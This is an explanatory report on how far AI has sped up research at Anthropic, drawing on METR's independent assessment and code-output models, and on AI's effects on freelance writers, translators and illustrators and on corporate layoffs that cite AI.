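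The wording may also have pushed people toward low answers. Anthropic told employees at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling out a higher risk level, and it put the key question under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 still gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five in direct messages, but did not ask the employees who had given lower answers to reconsider. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

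METR also doubted that anyone can answer such questions accurately, because the developers in its own first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their work. It concluded that the survey provided "little evidence" about the level of risk. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mostly because of its own tests and the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. It added that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing any researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the direction.

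Whether AI companies' staff overestimate or underestimate AI probably depends on the question. An employee who enjoys working with agents may overestimate how much time the agents save, but may underestimate the model when a high answer could complicate its release.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic has also published data on how much code its contributors merge, a measure that does not depend on anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, up from 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

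Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a model to estimate how much more research this represents. He assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before AI, that researchers divide their time sensibly, and that AI speeds up nothing except coding. In the simplest version,

research output = *C*^β × *O*^(1−β),

where *C* is the amount of code, *O* is everything else a researcher produces, such as ideas and written results, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code increases by a factor *M* and everything else stays the same, research output increases by a factor

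*U* = *M*^β.

Kwa sets β at one half, which makes *U* the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The choice of β matters a lot, because *U* would be 2 if researchers used to spend only a third of their time coding.

This version also fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, at 1. Kwa's more general version lets it vary. If AI makes each hour of coding *g* times as productive, then

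*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1).

Outsiders can't observe *g*, but they know that *M* is 8, so for any σ they can solve the two equations for *g* and *U*. Kwa's results include these:

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding (*g*) | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
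| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The estimate of *U* barely changes with σ because two effects almost cancel when researchers produce 8 times as much code, though they would not at every multiple. When σ is low, extra code is of little use by itself, so researchers spend less time coding. They can then produce 8 times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for other work. When σ is high, code is a good substitute for other work, so researchers spend most of their time coding and need a much smaller speed-up to produce the same amount.

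Kwa rules out elasticities below 0.5 because they require implausible speed-ups. But Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software production. If it were equally hard to substitute code for other research work, Kwa's equations would imply that AI makes coding about 270 times as fast, which hardly anyone would believe. So either research at Anthropic is more flexible than ordinary software production, or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

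Kwa partly allows for the second possibility in another version of the model, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. That version gives a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times. His central estimate is about 2.5.

His colleagues at METR disagree about how much they can infer from one figure. AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. This seems to have happened in METR's first trial, where developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing 8 by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much code, which lowers Kwa's estimate to around 2. He doubts the correction should be this large. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when the multiple was 2.5, and the company's newer models do not seem much wordier, so wordiness probably explains little of the rise from 2.5 to 8.

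Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa gives the example of METR staff redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, suggested that AI's code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very low value. Anthropic would then have about 2.5 times as much useful code, and Kwa's simplest formula would give a gain of 1.6 times. Rush thinks a doubling is plausible but that no single measure can establish it.

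Rush also questioned which people the figure covers. If Anthropic hired better programmers, for example, code per person would rise without any help from AI. Wilmers and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as those employees adopted new AI tools, though other changes at the company could also have raised output.

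Human attention limits how much of this extra output is useful. Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined records from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

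### METR's assessment with internal data

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal records to find out whether the company's progress had sped up. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself.

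METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fit the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

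Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those whose results a computer can grade. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is less clear whether the models are improving as quickly at messier work, where a good result is hard to define.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

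Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR's guess is too high. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments (R&D compute), and a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more of it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that AI's own share is below half once the growth in R&D compute is counted. METR's finding about training compute does not rebut his argument, because growth in training compute is not the same as growth in R&D compute.

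### What Anthropic said about its threshold

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its staff's answers. In April 2026 the company wrote that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its progress. In August it said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the August report and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used one indicator in that version to calculate that progress had sped up by 1.97 times.

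METR said publicly that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by July 15. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low at that time.

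Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Four days before that second filing, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, had argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

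The disagreement about what Anthropic has observed is partly about the baseline. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly during METR's baseline period, a doubling since then could still fall short of the policy's threshold.

### Were the staff right?

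A gain in staff productivity is not the same as a gain in the speed of AI progress, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait for computers. Greenblatt's rough formula for converting one into the other is

speed of progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If AI made staff 4 times as productive and R&D compute stayed the same, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). If the company also bought 4 times as much R&D compute, progress would be 4 times as fast. The table applies the formula to the staff's answers and to Kwa's estimate.

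| Gain in staff productivity | Speed of progress, same R&D compute | Speed of progress, R&D compute grows equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (median in the earlier system card) | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2.5 times (Kwa, second quarter of 2026) | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 4 times (median in March 2026) | 2.1 | 4 |
| 12 times (Slack polls in October 2026) | 3.9 | 12 |

METR estimated about 2 for October and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. The Slack figure is too high in either column. The March figure fits only if R&D compute barely grew, and a few weeks later Anthropic put the acceleration well below 2, so 4 was probably too high as well. Kwa's estimate fits METR's better than either of those figures does. The exponents are only one researcher's guess, but they would have to be very different to bring a 12-fold gain down to METR's range.

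The staff were right about the direction, and they reported large gains at least eight months before METR published its estimate. But their reports were less useful as an early warning than they look in hindsight, because developers in METR's first trial also reported a gain when AI was slowing them down. A forecaster in March 2026 therefore had little reason to think Anthropic's staff would have answered differently if their research had not sped up. The code figures, which had more than doubled in a single quarter, were better evidence. The staff may also have been right about how much faster they worked, since speed can increase far more than the value of the work, as it did in METR's survey of 349 workers.

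Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR wrote that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence and that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question.

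There is reason to give METR's judgment considerable weight, because it controlled its own conclusions and publicly contradicted the company that had given it access. But METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could lead to it losing access in future, and one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A forecaster can reasonably use METR's doubling as a central estimate for well-specified tasks, keep its wide range of 1.3 to 3, and be much less sure that AI caused 80 percent of that doubling. Other companies' staff may report similar multiples, but without a comparable assessment, those reports are weak evidence of how much faster those companies' models are improving.

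## Freelance translators, writers and illustrators who reported losing work

Freelancers were among the first to say that AI had reduced their income. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within about six months copywriters were telling reporters that clients had replaced them with it. Economists published the first measurement of the effect two months later, and it also showed a loss. It is harder to establish how much work freelancers lost and whether employees doing similar work should expect the same.

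### What freelancers reported

*ChatGPT took their jobs. Now they walk dogs and fix air conditioners* (Verma and De Vynck, *Washington Post*, June 2, 2023) tells several of these stories. One copywriter in the article lost all ten of his clients in four months, though one later hired him back, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT is Already Taking Jobs* (2023). Another, Olivia Lipkin, was an employee of a San Francisco startup that let her go in April without giving a reason. Business Insider reports that her managers had started to call her "Olivia/ChatGPT", and that she later saw them write that the software was cheaper than a full-time writer. Hanley's first-person account, *I Lost My Job to ChatGPT and Was Made Obsolete*, describes three months without work before she took a job handing out samples in grocery stores.

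Reporters writing about lost work look for people who have lost it, so their stories can't show how common the experience was. A survey can give a better estimate if enough people answer. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors. According to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024), 36 percent of translators and 26 percent of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems* reports 787 respondents, at most about 6 percent of the people invited. Only some of them were translators or illustrators, so each percentage is based on a smaller group.

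More people reported lower income than lost work. Among translators, 43 percent reported lower income, as did 37 percent of illustrators, according to downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators* (2024). A translator can keep every client and still earn less if the clients cut their rates.

### What the freelance platforms' records showed

Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement*, published on April 26, 2023, reported that translation apps had not reduced the number of job postings for language professionals. The claim was based on the OECD's *Not lost in translation*, which used job advertisements from 2015 to 2019. A forecaster who checked the copywriters' stories against this research that spring would have been reassured by data too old to show any effect of ChatGPT.

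More recent data came from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short projects. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, released their first results on July 31. The later version, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, covers about 80,000 freelancers from January 2022 through April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in work that ChatGPT affected less, such as data entry and video editing:

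effect = (change for writers) − (change for the comparison group).

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general fall in demand. By this measure, writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent.

The 2 percent figure probably understates the loss. Most freelancers on Upwork get no new job in a typical month, and the mathematical transformation the researchers used to handle these zeros doesn't give a true percentage. Two of their other results are easier to interpret. A writer's chance of getting any new job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and writers who did get work got about 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together these imply that writers got 0.90 × 0.953, or about 86 percent, of the jobs they would otherwise have had, a loss of roughly 14 percent. The true loss may be larger, because the data exclude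 writers who had closed their accounts by April 2023.

Hui and colleagues found no sign that a good record protected freelance writers, and some evidence that the best were hit hardest. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary by two of the same researchers, states this more firmly than the original results justify, since many of the differences were not statistically significant.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, measured what clients asked for rather than what freelancers got, using 1.39 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large platform they do not name. Their comparison group was data entry, audio and video work. The first column below is a rough calculation from their published averages, and the second gives their own estimates.

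| Type of work | Change in job posts after ChatGPT | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | −12% | |
| Writing | −39% | −30% |
| Software, apps and websites | −30% | −21% |
| Engineering | −21% | −10% |

A freelance writer in 2023 would have noticed something like the 39 percent fall. Part of it was a general decline that also affected video editors, so a writer who blamed AI for all of it would have exaggerated AI's effect by about a third. Still, AI's estimated share was large, and it appeared within eight months. *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) adds in its published version that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, but that more freelancers competed for each one.

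The evidence on images is less consistent. Hui and colleagues found that designers' and illustrators' earnings also fell by 5.2 percent after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. Demirci and colleagues found 18 percent fewer posts for graphic design. But another study of Upwork, *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), found a drop in text and coding work and none in image work.

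Later studies mostly confirm the fall in writing work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes research by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs. Demand rose for skilled freelancers in fields that complement AI, such as machine learning, but fell for beginners in those fields. In *Злоба пера*, Ionina (2026) cites a Higher School of Economics study that found a decline in freelance text work in Russia but no comparable decline in marketing or programming.

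### How early were the reports?

The *Post* published its article 59 days before Hui and colleagues released their first results. This short lead mostly reflects the time it takes to write a paper. Upwork's records already showed the effect in April 2023, and anyone who had collected its public freelancer profiles that month could have found it before the article appeared.

The Society of Authors survey gave no advance warning, because it began five months after the first measurement. It was even later for translators. Google Translate adopted neural networks in 2016 and 2017, which made its translations much better, and *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* found that clients on an online platform then bought fewer human translations. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their study because machine translation tools had already changed the field.

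### Translators before and after ChatGPT

The longest record comes from Llanos-Paredes and Frey, who studied translators in 695 local US labor markets after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. Frey also co-wrote the forecast that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk. The translator study found that translator employment did worse where people used the app more. To check that Google Translate was the cause, the researchers used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects how much people use the app but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none.

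Frey estimates that there were about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than otherwise expected. Employers probably never created most of these jobs, since Handel's figures show the occupation still growing between 2008 and 2018. Frey also notes that the US translation industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021, but by less than inflation.

Translators who kept working have described how their jobs changed. Many agencies now translate a text by machine and pay a freelancer to correct it. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a translator of television subtitles said that a large agency cut the rate it offered from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it made this change. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator, in Taiwan, said that checking a machine's work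 properly was two or three times harder than translating.

Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* is more hopeful. It reports that such hybrid services cost about 40 percent less than ordinary translation, so customers order more translation, and translators make up for lower rates by handling more words. This may be true for translators whose rates fell modestly, but it is hard to see how the subtitle translator could make up the loss this way. A count of jobs or projects would not distinguish between the two cases, so the anecdotes contain information that the platform studies lack.

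### Why freelancers notice first

A client can replace a freelancer with software by not ordering more work, whereas an employer has to dismiss an employee and may owe severance pay. "There is little friction in this marketplace," Hui said in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023), an announcement of the Upwork results.

Clients also buy freelance work by the piece. If AI can write a product description, the client no longer needs to pay a freelancer for it, whereas an employee who used to write it still has other work to do. The client can quickly judge the AI's version by reading it. In *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, Stephany (2026) argues that standardized skills are the most vulnerable on these platforms, while freelancers with complex expertise can use AI to expand what they offer.

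Official statistics are badly suited to detecting these losses because most of them leave out freelancers. The household survey includes them, but it counts people as employed if they did even one hour of paid work in the survey week, so a copywriter who loses nine of ten clients still counts as employed. Many platform freelancers also live abroad, and when an American company stops buying articles from a writer in Nairobi, US employment does not change.

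### Could something else explain the losses?

Hui and colleagues could not see jobs outside Upwork, so freelancers may have taken their work elsewhere. But they cite earlier research that few freelancers use several platforms and that clients rarely substitute between online and offline hiring. The Oxford Internet Institute's Online Labour Index, which covers several large marketplaces, also shows a steep decline. New translation projects fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to the Financial Times. That figure has no comparison group, so part of the fall could reflect a general slump.

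A slump in demand after the pandemic is a more serious possibility. The comparison groups control for the slump only if it affected all kinds of work equally. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) warns that economic shocks may account for part of the decline in exposed occupations. For example, the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022. If technology startups then cut their spending on blog posts and websites more than other clients cut their spending on data entry, the studies would wrongly attribute the difference to AI.

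The general slump may have enlarged the estimates, but it probably doesn't fully explain them. Before ChatGPT, Upwork's writers and the comparison group had followed similar trends. Demirci and colleagues also measured how often people searched Google for ChatGPT together with each kind of work, as in "ChatGPT writing". Job posts fell more for the kinds of work where these searches rose more, which a general slump would not explain.

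The surveys are more vulnerable, because people who have lost work have more reason to answer. If a share *s* of respondents report a loss, and people with a loss are *k* times as likely to respond as people without one, then

true share = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

Of the translators who responded, 36 percent reported losing work. If those who had lost work were twice as likely to respond as those who hadn't, the true share was 22 percent, and if they were five times as likely, it was 10 percent. Nobody knows how much more likely they were to respond, but even 10 percent would be a lot of translators.

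A more recent survey has the same problem. In 2026, 46 percent of 549 British illustrators said they had lost work to AI, and more than half said their income had fallen (Corrêa de Brito, 2026, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*). In its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators opened by listing harms such as reduced fees and imitation of artists' styles, and said it wanted evidence for decision-makers. Illustrators unaffected by AI had little reason to continue. The rise from 26 percent in the Society of Authors survey may be real, but the surveys came from different organizations and covered different groups of people.

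Asking freelancers whether they have lost work to AI doesn't show how much they lost, even if they answer accurately. In a survey of British photographers, 58 percent said they had lost work to AI, yet respondents' income had risen by 10 percent, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Freelancers lose and gain clients all the time, so they can lose a commission to AI and still have a good year. Resentment of AI may also influence whether they blame it for lost work. In ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026), 64 percent of 573 respondents said they would erase generative AI from the world if they could, up from 45 percent a year earlier.

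### What this implies for employees

Hui and colleagues caution that their estimates may not apply to ordinary employment, where a job combines many tasks. Suppose a marketing employee spends a fifth of her time writing, and AI reduces the need for that writing by 30 percent, as much as it reduced freelancers' job posts. Her employer then needs 6 percent less of her time. That is rarely enough to eliminate her position, although a department of twenty might leave one vacancy unfilled.

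National data on creative workers are mixed. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, describes a study of Gallup surveys and federal data that found little evidence that AI had broadly reduced artists' earnings. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, finds that US creative industries have lost more than 200,000 payroll jobs in four years. Nearly half of these were in film and sound recording, where studio mergers, production abroad and competition from social media all contributed. Publishing lost more than 70,000, but newspapers and magazines had been cutting jobs for decades. Every digital branch of the arts is shrinking while live entertainment grows, which Politano considers the clearest sign of AI's influence. But competition from social media could produce much the same pattern.

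Among employees, translators have had the experience most like that of freelancers, probably because one task makes up most of their job. Their share of US employment has fallen by almost 20 percent from its peak, and their typical wage is now below the national average, according to Financial Times figures that cover only employees. Much of the fall happened over the past five years, so it may have begun before ChatGPT, when translators were already competing with Google Translate.

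## Companies that named AI when they cut jobs

Freelancers often have to guess why a client stopped ordering work, but companies usually give a reason when they announce layoffs. In May 2026, US employers attributed a record 38,579 planned job cuts to AI, about 40 percent of all cuts announced that month. By October the figure had fallen to 1,265, and layoffs across the economy were near their lowest rate on record. The wave of AI layoffs that many had forecast did not arrive in 2026.

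### How Challenger counts job cuts

These figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it totals the job cuts US employers announced and sorts them by the employer's stated reason. AI first appeared among the reasons in May 2023, as Shin reported in *The A.I. job culling has already begun* (2023).

The table compares that month with four later ones. The figures come from Shin, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025), the same firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) for May, and Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The last column assumes employers lay off 1.6 million people every month, about the current level.

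| Month | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of announced cuts | Share of all layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 3,900 | 5% | 0.2% |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 20% | 1.9% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% | 2.4% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% | 0.1% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% | 1.3% |

The monthly count varies widely because a few large companies can dominate it. In 2025 it fell from 31,039 in October to about 6,300 in November and about 140 in December. That drop doesn't mean AI became less useful to employers.

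Procter & Gamble, the Ohio-based consumer goods maker, probably accounts for much of the rebound in AI job cuts in November 2026. The company said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and Ohio employers announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). If most of these cuts are Procter & Gamble's, then much of the rise in AI job cuts is planned over the next four years, and few of those workers have lost their jobs yet.

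The exchange operator CME Group (2026), which explains the report to traders, warns that announced cuts can include posts that are vacant or only planned, and that some cuts never take place. The figures are also not seasonally adjusted, and layoffs tend to fall in summer, so part of the decline after May was normal. But the summer lull can't explain why AI's share of the cuts fell from 40 percent to 3 percent.

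Totals vary by tracker. *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), last updated in early October 2026, put the number of people affected in 2026 at more than 170,000. Challenger counted about 120,000 through September.

### 208,000 layoffs out of 67 million

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That sounds like a lot, but US employers lay off an enormous number of people even in good times. If they laid off about 1.6 million a month throughout those 42 months, AI's share was

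208,000 ÷ (42 × 1.6 million) = 208,000 ÷ 67.2 million ≈ 0.3 percent.

The 1.6 million includes people fired for poor performance. Even if they were half, AI's share would be only 0.6 percent. Two-thirds of the cuts Challenger has attributed to AI since 2023 came in 2026, so the recent share is higher, about 0.8 percent for January through November.

Journalists more often report that employers cited AI for 21 percent of the cuts they announced in 2026, which is also correct. The two figures differ so much because most layoffs are never publicly announced. The 692,510 cuts that employers announced in those eleven months equal only about 4 percent of the layoffs that took place.

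Nobody knows how often AI played a part in the other 96 percent. If it never did, the total would be about 13,000 AI layoffs a month in 2026. If it did as often as in the announced cuts, the total would be more than 300,000, which is hard to believe because technology companies account for a quarter of announced cuts but employ a far smaller share of workers. Jeffrey Dixon's survey of workers implied about 120,000 a month, but workers often have to guess at the cause, so the true number is probably lower.

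Goldman's total also leaves out jobs that disappear without a layoff, such as when a company freezes hiring or doesn't replace people who leave. In June, the bank estimated that AI's overall effect in the industries most affected was a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month. That is more than twice the average of 5,000 a month it counted from announced layoffs, but still too small to notice in a monthly jobs report.

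But the total also includes cuts that companies would have made anyway and cuts for which AI was only one of several reasons. Correcting for these would make the 0.3 percent figure even smaller.

### Layoffs and unemployment claims in late 2026

Official data show very few layoffs of any kind. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) reports that employers laid off 1 percent of their workers in October 2026, near the historic low. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the lowest since May 1969, when the country had far fewer workers. ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026) quotes an economist who distrusts that week's figure because Thanksgiving makes the seasonal adjustment unreliable. But the four-week average was also low, at 194,000, and weekly claims had not exceeded 230,000 all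 year.

These numbers rule out a large wave of AI layoffs but not a small one. The government rounds the layoff rate to a tenth of a percentage point, or about 160,000 people a month, so AI could be causing 50,000 layoffs a month without changing the published rate. Laid-off office workers with generous severance pay may also file for unemployment benefits late or not at all.

Job openings are more informative here because they are reported by industry. Irwin reports that in October openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two areas that people often consider vulnerable to AI. One month of data proves little, and an opening doesn't always lead to a hire. Hiring has been weak for some time, which fits the Beige Book's reports that firms use AI to avoid filling posts.

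Announcements were already a poor guide to layoffs in 2025. Employers announced 65 percent more cuts in the first ten months than a year earlier, yet actual layoffs stayed low at least through mid-September, according to Carrier Management (2025). A forecaster who treated the announcements as an early sign of mass unemployment would have been wrong in both years.

### The question on New York's layoff notices

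Executives have a motive to blame AI when they explain layoffs to investors. Kate Fortmueller, who studies film and television labor at Georgia State University, said in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) that AI often seems to be a "convenient boogey-man" for cuts that chief executives want to make to please shareholders.

Employers in New York State must notify the state at least 90 days before a mass layoff. In March 2025, the state added a checkbox to the notification form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Employers that tick the box must name the technology. They file the form with the state, so they have no investors to impress when they answer. In a little more than a year, over 160 companies filed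 notices, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

If AI or automation contributed to 2 percent of mass layoffs and these 160 companies all answered honestly, the chance that none of them would tick the box would be 0.98^160, or about 4 percent. So either technology contributed to less than about 2 percent of mass layoffs, or some employers didn't answer honestly.

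The second explanation is easy to believe. A company gains nothing by ticking the box, and doing so may attract attention from regulators, unions and reporters. "Contributed" is also vague enough that a lawyer could advise leaving the box blank if the company reorganized a department around AI without replacing any particular person. A blank box is therefore almost no evidence of whether AI contributed to the cuts, and the same is true of an executive's claim to investors. But the contrast does show that employers choose their explanation to suit the audience, which is a good reason to discount Challenger's count.

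New laws may provide better evidence of whether AI caused a layoff. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill that requires employers in California to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). Three states now have a rule of this kind, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). The California law did not change the existing penalties, and an employer can still argue that AI wasn't the cause. The disclosures will be most useful when compared with what companies tell investors. If a company tells investors that AI let it cut a thousand jobs but tells California that AI caused none of the cuts, at least one of the statements is misleading.

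### Klarna, Salesforce and Block

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. That December its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI could already do all the jobs people do. He also said Klarna had stopped hiring about a year earlier and shrunk from 4,500 to 3,500 employees, mostly by not replacing those who left.

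Klarna had reasons to shrink besides AI. Its valuation fell from $45.6 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion a year later, and it laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to present itself as lean and technologically advanced.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that service quality had suffered. The company began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the AI assistant and later said that it was doing the work of more than 800 agents, though some commentators had taken the renewed hiring as proof that AI had failed there. The original report that AI could answer a large share of routine questions seems to have been right, but Siemiatkowski was wrong to extend it to every job. His admission about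 quality is better evidence than his earlier boasts because it was embarrassing for a company about to go public.

Outside contractors employed many of the agents whose work Klarna's assistant took over. Klarna could use fewer of these agents without announcing layoffs, and an American count of job cuts would miss the reduction.

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said on a podcast in late summer 2025 that AI had let him cut his customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells the AI agents he credited, so he was also advertising its product. The company said it had moved hundreds of the affected employees into other work, such as sales, so the cut of 4,000 support jobs did not mean 4,000 layoffs, though someone who read only the headline would probably have assumed it did.

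The payments company Block made one of the most drastic cuts. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs, and its share price jumped. Dorsey said that the business was strong and that AI tools now let smaller teams do more. He predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

Dorsey also conceded, when critics pressed him, that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic. It had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and more than 12,000 three years later. Even after the cut, it was about one and a half times as large as before the pandemic, so the earlier hiring alone could explain the whole reduction. Dorsey may still be right about his own company, but his prediction about other companies looks much too strong, since employers' layoffs stayed near record lows for the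 rest of the year.

A company's claim that it needs fewer people because of AI is hard to check without a measure of output. An outsider would need to know whether the company kept producing as much with fewer people, and for how long. The health check company iKang gave a more useful account of its radiologists than Dorsey gave of his staff, because it reported how many images they read before and after the change.

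### When AI spending replaces payroll

Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI, even when AI does none of those employees' work. A company that spends an extra billion dollars on chips and data centers may fund it by cutting payroll, which is one of its largest expenses. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April 2026 that AI was replacing "the money for those roles," whether or not it was replacing individual jobs.

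The sums are large enough to make this plausible. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman estimates companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026. Annual US investment in AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of GDP.

This explanation fits technology companies best. They announced 178,450 job cuts from January through November 2026, more than any other industry, and the largest of them are also building the data centers. The explanation is less convincing for Procter & Gamble or for the insurer Allstate, which also named AI when it announced cuts in November, because neither is in the business of building data centers. A rich company can also fund chips by borrowing or by paying its shareholders less, so cutting staff is a choice, even if an executive says the money had to come from payroll.

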